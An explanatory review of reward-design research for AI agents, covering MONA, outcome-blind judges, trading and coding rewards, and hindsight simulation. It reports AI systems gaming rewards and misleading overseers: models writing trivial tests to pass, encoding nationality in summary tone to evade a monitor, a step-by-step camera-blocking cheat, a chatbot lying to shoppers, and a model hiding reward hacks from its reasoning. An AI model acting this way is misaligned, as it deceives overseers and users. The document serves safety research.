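Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove their claim about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward credited to the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, they end at the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a later hack, even one the overseer could not recognize.

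The proof leaves one incentive in place, which is for the agent to make its current action look more useful than it is. Goel and colleagues' plan writer, which acts only once for each goal, had the same incentive and learned to please its grader with superfluous details. The proof also doesn't guarantee good behavior, because an agent might find a hack by chance or carry over a habit from other training.

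### Two experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments designed to allow multi-step hacking. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, and had two steps each. Ordinary training and MONA used identical rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward also counted for the first step.

In the programming environment, the model wrote ten tests for a simple Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. The reward for the code depended on the share of these tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it could otherwise solve the problems too well for training to improve it.

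With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its function returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a function that called Python's built-in sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, the models trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on high-quality tests they had not written.

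In the loan environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only that summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A second model penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

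The ordinarily trained model scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered a penalty. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's score stayed near 0.4.

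The penalty did not cause the model to hide its reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspect that the original model already tended not to mention nationality and that this tendency shaped what it learned.

Neither environment hid the outcome completely, since both models received rewards at the second step for passing tests or correct loan decisions. These experiments therefore show the effect of no longer counting outcomes for earlier steps, but not of removing them from the reward entirely.

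### The camera and the two boxes

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right end of the bottom row watches the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step. An episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole, or after 50 steps. The designers want the agent to push in exactly one box.

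The agent can earn more by cheating:

1. It pushes one box into the bottom row, between the camera and the hole.
2. It pushes the other box into the hole, for example down the left-hand column. The camera cannot see this, so the episode continues and the agent has earned 1.
3. It pushes the blocking box along the bottom row into the hole and earns another 1.

Suppose the intended route takes 6 steps and the cheating route takes 20. The intended route gets a reward of 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, and the cheating route gets 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. Even a cheating route that used all 50 steps would get 1.50, so ordinary reinforcement learning favors cheating wherever it is possible.

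For MONA, Farquhar and colleagues simulated an ideal overseer. They computed a policy that pushes in exactly one box as quickly as possible, and set the approval for an action to the reward this policy could still collect afterwards. A move that leaves 5 steps on the intended route would therefore get more approval than starting to block the camera, after which the intended route would take 7 steps.

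| Next move | Immediate reward | Approval | MONA total | Reward for the whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards scoring with one box | −0.01 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Towards blocking the camera | −0.01 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.80 |

MONA favors the intended move because blocking the camera only delays the policy the overseer has in mind, and the second box's reward is not counted in the MONA total. If the camera were already blocked and the second box stood next to the hole, pushing it in would earn 1 immediately, and looking only one step ahead would not prevent that. MONA works here because the agent has no reason to block the camera in the first place.

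The margin in this example is only 0.02, so a small error by the overseer could reverse the choice. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, agents did the intended task less reliably. Counting rewards from a few more steps ahead helped. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating, but agents cheated again at longer horizons.

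The researchers also started MONA training from a policy that always cheated, to check that MONA does more than keep agents from discovering the trick. The policy stopped cheating and learned the intended behavior.

### From foresight to achieved outcomes

The approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct it, roughly from safest to least safe.

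| Where the approval comes from | What it can reward |
|---|---|
| The overseer forecasts how they would finish the task themselves | Only steps that fit a plan the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer forecasts how useful the step will be to the agent | Steps whose value the overseer can see |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | Also hacks that the forecaster expects to pay off |
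| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or for real, and the result counts | Also steps that nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the result counts | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task for real, and its rewards become the approval | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards |

The setup in the last row brings back ordinary reinforcement learning because rᴵ + rᴬ is the ordinary objective when rᴬ equals the expected sum of discounted later rewards. Training still optimizes over only one step, but the approval now includes the later rewards that MONA had removed.

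An experiment with the loan environment tested an approval close to the one in the fourth row. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, but the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the frozen model's decision. Using a separate model for the second step did not prevent this, because the approval still depended on the decision that followed from the summary.

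The third row matters most for language-model judges that have learned to predict success. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 accurately forecast the gain from using a data column that leaked the answer. If that forecast had served as the approval score, it would have rewarded using the leak. It is safer to ask the judge whether a step is a sensible way to do the task than whether it will raise the score. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second row to be the right choice often, but they did not compare all six in a realistic setting.

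### A reproduction with learned overseers

The ideal overseer in Camera Dropbox starts with the right policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaces it with overseers that learn from examples. Two classifiers estimate the probabilities that an action belongs to intended behavior and to cheating, and the difference between these probabilities is used as the approval.

| Training method | Cheating | Intended behavior | Training steps |
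|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from result files included with the original code. Heath confirmed the published contrast from these files but did not retrain the agents, so the figures are not an independent replication. Heath did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which computes the best policy directly instead of training a neural network.

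The learned overseer's 0% is weak evidence of safety. Its agent had about 1/650 as much training as the agents in the first two rows, and mostly failed to do anything useful. Its average return was −0.363, not far from the −0.50 an agent gets for using all 50 steps without scoring. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance to cheat with two. With more training, it might have learned to do the task or to cheat.

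Heath points out that the approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. The overseers were logistic classifiers, which are much simpler than language models, and most settings were run only once. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a language-model judge would do in this role. They do show that MONA's near-perfect score depended on an overseer that isn't available in real tasks.

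### What the agent cannot learn

MONA's main drawback is that an agent will not learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see the point of its early steps. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, who only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer who had to rate the move before seeing how the game turned out would probably have rejected it, and MONA would then have trained the program not to play it.

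The agent can still become better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each step equals the reward an expert would collect from then on, an agent that perfectly optimizes the MONA objective does at least as well as the expert. At each step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. An overseer can also recognize a good step they would not have thought of. But if a strategy turns out better than the overseer believed, the agent cannot learn this from its success.

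For the Django bug, this limitation has an advantage. An overseer who approved of the patch would not withdraw the reward because a hidden test required the text "0-0-0", so the agent would not learn to guess arbitrary details. But the agent would also not learn that a patch was broken if the overseer had approved of it. Some researchers therefore argue that feedback given before the consequences are known is misleading, and others add the outcome back into the reward.

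The size of a step also matters. If a single step covers an entire patch, the agent can put a complete hack inside it, such as code that recognizes the expected tests and returns the answers they check for. MONA does nothing about such a hack unless the overseer notices it. Smaller steps are easier to check, but they require more judgments, and the overseer has to see how each step fits into the whole.

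Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect reward hacking and correct the reward. They suggested it where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and a monitor might miss some. Ordinary training to satisfy such a monitor could teach an agent to hide its failures, as the loan model hid nationality in its tone.

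## Combining an outcome-blind score with the outcome

A designer can hide the outcome from the judge and still include it in the reward by using a fixed formula to combine the judge's score for the process with the outcome. Knowledge of the outcome then can't affect the judge's score, but the reward still drops if the agent stops fixing bugs. In the Verilog experiment, combining the judge's score with the test results afterwards picked correct programs more often than showing the judge those results did. In training, the formula matters a lot because it determines how far good reasoning can make up for a bad result.

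### Stock picks with noisy returns

Trading is a hard test of this idea because foolish picks often make money. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to pick Chinese stocks. For each trading day from July 2024 to June 2025, the model received a briefing of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) on news and prices, along with one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for sustainable dividends. It wrote out its reasoning and then named its stocks. The return r was the gain on those stocks over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the gain of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. GRPO compared eight answers to each briefing.

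A second model, Doubao-seed-1.8, judged the answers without seeing r. Software first selected the passages of the briefing most relevant to the chosen stocks, which cut the judge's reading to about 10,000 tokens. The judge then gave three scores between 0 and 1:

- factuality: does the evidence support the reasoning?
- deduction: does the decision follow from the reasoning?
- consistency: does the evidence support the decision?

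The process score s is the average of the three scores, which measure only whether evidence, reasoning and decision agree. An example in the paper shows why such checks are useful. The model had to look for distressed companies with new managers. It noted repeatedly that the briefing mentioned no new managers, then recommended five companies anyway because their results or forecasts looked good. A later rise in their prices would not reveal this flaw. However, a consistent argument can score 1 even if nothing in the briefing predicts prices.

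### Two reward formulas

Sun and colleagues tried two ways of combining s with r. The fixed formula adds them:

reward = r + 2s

The dynamic formula multiplies the return by a factor that depends on s:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive, and r × (2 − s) otherwise

For a gain or loss of 4%, the dynamic formula gives these rewards:

| Result | Process score 0.1 | Process score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
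| 4% gain | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | 4 × 1.4 = 5.6 |
| 4% loss | −4 × 1.9 = −7.6 | −4 × 1.1 = −4.4 |

Better reasoning raises the reward in both rows, but the return still determines whether the reward is positive or negative. A lucky trade with bad reasoning gets a reward of 2.4, while an unlucky trade with good reasoning gets −4.4, so training favors the lucky one. Better reasoning can change the ranking only among gains or among losses, as when a well-reasoned gain of 2% gets 2.8 and beats the badly reasoned gain of 4%.

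The dynamic formula is equivalent to 1.25r + |r|(s − 0.75), where |r| is the absolute value of the return. The same improvement in reasoning therefore adds twice as much to the reward on a stock that moves 8% as on one that moves 4%. Luck still affects how much the process score counts, even though it cannot change the score itself.

Under the fixed formula, a given improvement in reasoning always adds the same amount to the score. If r is in percent, the lucky trade still scores higher, at 4.2 against −2.2 for the unlucky one. But the process score can outweigh differences in return of up to two percentage points, even when one trade makes a small gain and the other a small loss.

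Simply multiplying r by s would give the model an incentive to reason badly about picks that are likely to lose. A 4% loss would give a reward of −3.6 with good reasoning (s = 0.9) but only −0.4 with bad reasoning (s = 0.1). When Sun and colleagues tried this, the average process score was 0.711 on gains and 0.578 on losses. With the dynamic formula, the average on losses was 0.966.

*Alpha-R1* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a close variant in a system that chooses which numerical signals to use when picking stocks. A judge with no access to future returns gives a penalty P between 0 and 1 for flaws such as contradictions and invented facts, and the adjusted reward is r − |r|P. A 4% loss again gives a reward of −7.6 when P is 0.9 and −4.4 when P is 0.1, but a 4% gain gives only 0.4 and 3.6, respectively. The main ablation experiments don't remove the judge's penalty, so the system's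 high reported returns are not evidence that the penalty helped.

### Returns in China and the United States

Sun and colleagues tested the models on data from July to October 2025, in the Chinese market and, without further training, in the US market. The figures for the trained models are averages over five random seeds.

| Training reward | China: return | China: process score | China: hallucination rate | US: return | US: process score | US: hallucination rate |
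|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.6% | 0.90 | 1.9% | 16.9% | 0.77 | 6.9% |
| Return only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 22.5% | 12.6% | 0.66 | 14.1% |
| Fixed formula | 39.4% | 0.96 | 0.4% | 11.4% | 0.76 | 9.2% |
| Dynamic formula | 37.8% | 0.97 | 0.1% | 15.3% | 0.78 | 8.0% |

In China, training on returns alone raised returns but made the reasoning much worse. Adding the process score prevented this without lowering returns. This is the best evidence for combining the two, but it is weaker than it looks because the process score was part of the training reward, so it was bound to rise, and the paper does not define its hallucination rate. The models may have learned to reason more soundly, or only to write what this judge accepts.

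In the US, every trained model earned less than the original and hallucinated more. The model trained with the dynamic formula did best among the trained models, but its 2.7-point lead over the one trained on returns alone is smaller than the standard deviation between its runs (4.3 points). Its process score was almost the same as the original model's.

All four versions earned higher returns than the market indexes, which rose 17.9% in China and 10.4% in the US. But both indexes had higher returns relative to their volatility than any of the four versions. The test also covered only four months of rising prices, which is a short period for testing a method meant to separate skill from luck.

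When the judge read the whole briefing instead of selected passages, the trained model's return in China fell to 26.5%, below that of the original model. A poor-quality process score can therefore hurt performance even when the reward also includes the outcome.

### Does the blind score filter out luck?

Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the dynamic formula. They split the return into r = r* + ξ, where r* is the part due to reasoning and ξ is the part due to luck. They argue that if a gain comes from luck, the judge will score the reasoning near 0. The formula then halves the gain, which cuts the variance of its noise to a quarter (0.5² = 0.25).

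The argument depends on the judge scoring lucky trades low, on the grounds that the rationale "cannot logically verify the serendipitous outcome". But the judge doesn't see the outcome, and luck affects a trade only after the model has decided, so a careful trade gets the same score whether luck helps or hurts it. If a careful trade scores 0.9 and gets lucky, its gain is multiplied by 1.4 and the variance of its noise nearly doubles.

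High reasoning scores also introduce a bias toward volatile stocks. At 0.97, the dynamic version's average score in China, the formula multiplies gains by about 1.47 and losses by about 1.03. A stock that is equally likely to gain or lose 4% then earns an average reward of about 0.9, and one that is equally likely to gain or lose 8% earns about 1.8, although both have an expected return of zero. The dynamic version had the largest fall from a peak in China (12.0%, against 9.8% for the original model), but the fixed version, whose formula lacks this bias, fell almost as far.

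A weaker version of the argument could still hold. If well-reasoned trades earn more on average, giving them more weight strengthens the signal relative to the noise. Sun and colleagues could test whether blind scores predict later returns, much as Yan and colleagues tested whether process scores add to the visible verdict. A comparison between models gives no evidence that better reasoning earns more. In the US, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest return of all the models tested (21.3%) and the lowest process score (0.47). The scores might still distinguish better from worse trades by the same model.

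### Choosing between patches

Test results for code are usually less random than stock returns, but tests can be missing or wrong. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a 32B agent attempt each SWE-bench Verified task 26 times and compared ways of picking one patch. One method ran the project's existing tests and new ones written by another agent. A second used a 14B judge that read the bug report, trajectory and patch without running anything, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. Current agents score far higher, but the comparison is still informative.

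| How to pick a patch | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 34.4% |
| The judge's score | 42.8% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| The judge's score and tests | 51.0% |
| A perfect picker | 64.4% |

The two methods had different weaknesses. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the best correct patch from the best incorrect one, so many patches tied. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed right ones. The judge gave finer scores but could overrate a patch when the agent sounded confident.

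Jain and colleagues kept only the patches with the highest judge scores, then ranked those by the number of tests passed, using the judge's score (between 0 and 1) to break ties. A low blind score could therefore eliminate a candidate with a good result, unlike in *Trade-R1*. Without the judge-score filter, the share of tasks solved fell from 51.0% to 49.8%.

To check what the judge relied on, Jain and colleagues also trained a version that saw only the patch, and the share of tasks solved fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They took this drop as a sign that the judge relied on indirect clues such as the agent's thoughts, since only the patch determines whether the bug is fixed. But a trajectory also contains real evidence that a judge can reasonably use, such as error messages and test output.

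In a second check, Jain and colleagues took one wrong patch that the judge had accepted and looked for the passages to which the judge's network gave the most weight. The top two were the agent's own claims of success, including "Great! The fix works." Such weights are only a rough guide to why a model reached its verdict, but the result fits Advani's finding that claims of success mislead judges. The judge in *R2E-Gym* could not see the hidden tests, but it could see the agent's own tests and closing claims.

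### Tests and a judge in the same training reward

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, used a similar judge in reinforcement learning. It reads up to 256,000 tokens, enough for every run in their evaluation, and returns a score s between 0 and 1. The reward has three levels:

- 1 + s if the hidden tests pass
- s if the agent finishes but the tests fail
- s − 0.5 if the agent does not finish

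A passing run almost always earns more than a failing one, but the gap can be small. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to the sensible Django patch that failed because it didn't return "0-0-0", and 0.2 to a careless patch that happened to return it. The rewards are 0.9 and 1.2, compared with 0 and 1 if only the tests counted. The judge's scores also let the agent learn from a group of attempts that all fail the tests.

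An agent trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained with tests alone. The gain of 3 points, or 15 tasks, is modest, but the combined reward also did better on four other benchmarks.

| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
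| Judge only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| A poorly calibrated judge | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

On these benchmarks, training on the judge alone worked about as well as training on tests alone. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge-only agent improved faster at first but made less progress later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the judge's scores.

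The last row shows how much damage a bad judge can do. In an earlier comparison, two judges were almost equally good at picking the best of several runs, raising the share of tasks solved by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When their scores were used as rewards, one judge led to steady progress and the other made training collapse. Training uses every score, while picking the best run only requires the top score to be right. The judges' AUCs differed by 0.095, and the better judge's stated probabilities were about three times closer to the actual success rates. Shum and colleagues had trained the two judges on different data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences caused the collapse.

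This judge is prompted to assess whether the agent resolved the user's request, so its score is a forecast of the outcome, not a process score. Adding this score to the test result smooths a pass-or-fail reward but does not reward careful work in itself.

### Rubrics and answer checks in mathematics

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the outcome reward altogether in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They wanted to prevent models from reaching correct answers through unsound reasoning, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. A "miracle step" is a sudden jump to the correct result, without a derivation, after the reasoning has gone wrong or stopped leading toward it.

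For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric covering the strategy, the calculations and the logical links between steps. A 4B judge, trained to reproduce Gemini's scores, then graded each solution. The judge saw the problem, the rubric and the complete solution, including the final answer, but not the answer key. It was only partly blind to the outcome, because it could work through the problem and recognize a correct answer. Mang and colleagues also used the answer key to filter the training problems, dropping those that Gemini had answered wrongly.

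They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, one rewarded with the rubric score and the other with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then gave each copy 1,024 attempts at each of 30 competition problems. The rubric-trained model found at least one correct and sound solution for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the other. Rewarding the process also led to more correct answers. When sound reasoning was not required, the figures were about 84% and 58%. The rubric-trained model was also ahead on three other benchmarks.

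Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the judge, and also decided which solutions were sound. By its count, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. But the count left out unsound solutions that had received full marks under the rubric. A model that exploited the rubric would learn to write solutions like these, and 17.6% of the solutions that the 4B judge gave full marks were unsound.

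Human labels suggest a smaller improvement. People checked a sample of correct answers from each model and found unsound reasoning in 152 of 403 from the answer-trained model (38%) and 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained model (33%), a difference that could be due to chance. The labels also show that Gemini was not biased towards the rubric-trained model, since for each model it rejected about 17% of the solutions people considered sound.

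Mang and colleagues also tried a reward that was three-quarters rubric score and one-quarter answer check, but reported only its effect on the length of solutions. Their study therefore compares the two kinds of reward but does not show whether combining them works better.

### Step labels computed from later success

Whether a judge that scores single steps avoids outcomes depends on its training labels. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label steps. A cheaper method stops a solution after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and labels the step with the share of correct endings. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step gets 0.75. Canale and Soulis scored repairs to failed runs in much the same way.

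A judge trained on such labels doesn't need to see how a new run ends. But each label is an average of outcomes, so the judge learns which steps tend to come before success, whether or not they are sound. Averaging over several continuations reduces the effect of luck in any one of them, but a shortcut that works every time still gets a high label.

In mathematics, the shortcut can be recalling the answer. When Mang and colleagues made their answer-trained model respond without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark, and for 83% of the problems on which it had produced miracle steps. A model that can recall an answer may reach it even after a broken step, which then gets a good label. For the Django bug, trying "0-0-0" would get a high label because the continuations pass the hidden test, while a sensible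 edit would get a low one. Using such labels as MONA's approval would bring back the later results that MONA removes.

The code judges have the same problem for whole runs. Shum and colleagues trained theirs on about 100,000 runs labeled by test results. They left out tasks that no attempt had solved, which often have unfair tests. This filter does not remove wrong patches that pass or unfair tests that agents sometimes satisfy. To keep outcomes out of a step score, the labels must come from someone who rates the step itself without knowing how the run ended. Even Lightman and colleagues' human labels fall short of this, because the labelers knew the correct final answer.

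## What agents learn when the judge never sees the outcome

When the reward excludes every outcome, nothing in training shows when the judge is wrong. A plan that reads well but would fail gets the same reward as one that would work. Judges already tend to be lenient toward unexecuted plans, so an agent may learn to write plans and rationales that only look sound, since this can be easier than doing sound work.

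### Rating advice before its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method built around this objection. It targets reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making chatbots helpful. In RLHF, an evaluator compares two conversations, and training makes replies like those in the preferred one more likely. The evaluator usually chooses right after the conversation, before anyone has acted on the advice. The choice therefore depends on the evaluator's forecast of how the advice will turn out, which is based partly on what the chatbot said.

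Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. Buying a suitable set at the best price is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. A chatbot falsely says that one set has 8K, which leaves the customer 90% sure of it. The customer now expects buying that set to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest chatbot would lead the customer to buy nothing, which is worth 0. The lie therefore looks better than honesty at the time of purchase, but it turns out worse when the television arrives without 8K and the purchase is worth −1.

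Liang and colleagues describe the difference with two averages:

foresight value = average utility over the situations the evaluator believes possible

hindsight value = average utility over the situations a world model considers possible

A world model predicts what will happen. The chatbot's words can change the evaluator's beliefs, but they cannot change the world model's predictions if the designers leave the conversation out of its prompt. The words still affect what the customer buys, as good advice should.

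The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), adds an outcome before the rating:

1. A real or simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. The world model simulates the result, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K.
3. The evaluator learns the result and then says which of two conversations was better.
4. Training uses these comparisons just as RLHF would.

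With "partial hindsight", the evaluator learns only about the product the customer bought. With "oracle hindsight", the evaluator gets the full information.

### Chatbots that advise shoppers

In the main experiments, two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as chatbots advising customers choosing among three products. The chatbot could read a table of prices and features, while the customer had to ask it about the features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the results and served as the judge. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. They scored true utility as in the television example, except that the score for a suitable purchase was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

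When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate feedback with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. But its customers' average utility was −0.71, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. Training with partial hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much weaker model simulated the results. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in restaurant recommendations and course advising.

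Two hundred people then shopped with versions of Llama-3-8B. They rated the chatbot once after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
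| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots looked equally good on the first rating, so an evaluator who never learned the results would have had no reason to prefer the one that gave better advice. The evidence is limited despite the number of participants, because they saw only ten shopping scenarios, with chatbot replies written in advance.

Partial hindsight still allowed subtler misleading advice. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and, under partial hindsight, would never have learned about the cheaper one. The purchase still met the requirement and scored 770/950, or 0.81.

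### What the proof covers

Liang and colleagues prove that an evaluator who sees enough consequences will choose almost like one who sees them all. Suppose the evaluator sees N steps of what follows each conversation. The probability of preferring conversation A to conversation B then lies in the range

σ(β(R_A − R_B ± e)), where e = γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

R_A and R_B are the total rewards from the two conversations, and β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better one. The function σ converts the result into a probability. As before, γ is the discount on later rewards, and e limits how much the unseen steps can matter. If γ is 0.9 and each reward lies between 0 and 1, e is 9 when N is 0 and about 0.05 when N is 50.

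The proof assumes that rewards stay within fixed limits and that the evaluator, though fallible, tends to choose the conversation with the higher total reward. It does not show that the simulator will predict consequences correctly. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation. But a chatbot can exploit an error without causing it. If the simulator overrates one brand of television, training will reward steering customers to that brand.

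### Whether to trust the evaluator's forecast

In MONA, an overseer approves each step before seeing what it leads to, so the method relies on the kind of forecast that RLHS is designed to avoid. Neither method needs real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed MONA, worry that an agent can game real outcomes. Liang and colleagues, who proposed RLHS, would welcome them but point to the practical and ethical difficulties of exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice.

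The disagreement is about what an agent can manipulate more easily. MONA still rewards an agent for overselling a step. RLHS reduces that reward, but it lets later events affect the reward again, so an agent can earn reward for anything that works in the simulator. Farquhar and colleagues' loan model did something similar when its approval was determined by a frozen model's later decision.

The shopping experiments put foresight at a disadvantage because the evaluator depended on the chatbot for the facts. Whether a television has 8K is a fact about the present, and it was in the chatbot's table. A judge with the same table could have caught the lie without learning anything about the purchase. Liang and colleagues present the problem as one of mistaken predictions, and distinguish it from earlier work on evaluators who cannot see everything an AI does. But they did not test a judge with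 the table, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required hindsight.

These results are therefore most worrying when the judge sees only a plan or a rationale, because the agent is then the main source of facts. A judge that also sees tool outputs can check the agent's claims against them.

The experiments also left out the main reason for hiding outcomes, which is that good advice can turn out badly by chance. A television either had the required feature or did not, so chance played almost no part after the purchase. If some sets had arrived broken, evaluators with outcome bias might have marked down honest advice. A simulator that consistently exaggerated breakdowns would have pushed the chatbot away from good recommendations.

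### How reasoning sways a judge

An agent can also mislead a judge without having been trained against it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked ten models whether answers to factual and mathematical questions were correct. Each judge saw the question and answer, either alone or with the reasoning the answering model had written first. The judges had to reply "certain" or "uncertain" without reasoning beforehand.

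The table shows the share of wrong answers that judges accepted on 500 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. These shares were calculated from the published figures, which are shares of all answers.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, no reasoning shown | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, reasoning shown | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, no reasoning shown | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, reasoning shown |
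|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

When the small Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, its reasoning misled the weak judge but helped two of the three strong judges find errors. In one case, the reasoning placed a Green Day song on the wrong album and then invented a story about the woman in the song's video. Claude improved at finding errors after seeing the reasoning, but it also rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%.

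DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge in the table. GPT-4o's verdicts were right 88.0% of the time without the reasoning and 51.6% with it, not much better than the 46.4% it would have scored by accepting every answer. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organized even when its answer is wrong. This is evidence against the hope that a capable judge will notice a capable agent's errors. But the judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and today's might do better, especially if they could reason before giving a verdict.

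To find out what the judges were responding to, the team inserted four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The answers and the reasons for them stayed the same. In this sample, 44.8% of the answers were right. When the statements came at the start, GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. When they came at the end, GPT-4o's rate fell only to 39.2%.

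Making all four statements false lowered Qwen3-8B's approval rate further, from 61.0% to 47.6%, but GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 18.4% to 23.4%. Factual errors thus affected the judges less consistently than a break in the flow of the text. A judge could reasonably treat stray facts about the solar system as a sign that something had gone wrong. Still, if a judge reacts so strongly to presentation, an agent can easily raise its score by changing how it presents its work.

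Tu and colleagues measured verdicts on answers, not process scores. But they doubt that a model can reliably assess the longer argument for an answer if it cannot tell whether the answer is right.

### When the reasoning itself earns the reward

Training can change what a model writes about its reasons without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the accident in more detail, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage.

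During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning might have thought that the penalty was working.

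Google compared this run with a similar one in which the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the comparison run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first one. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

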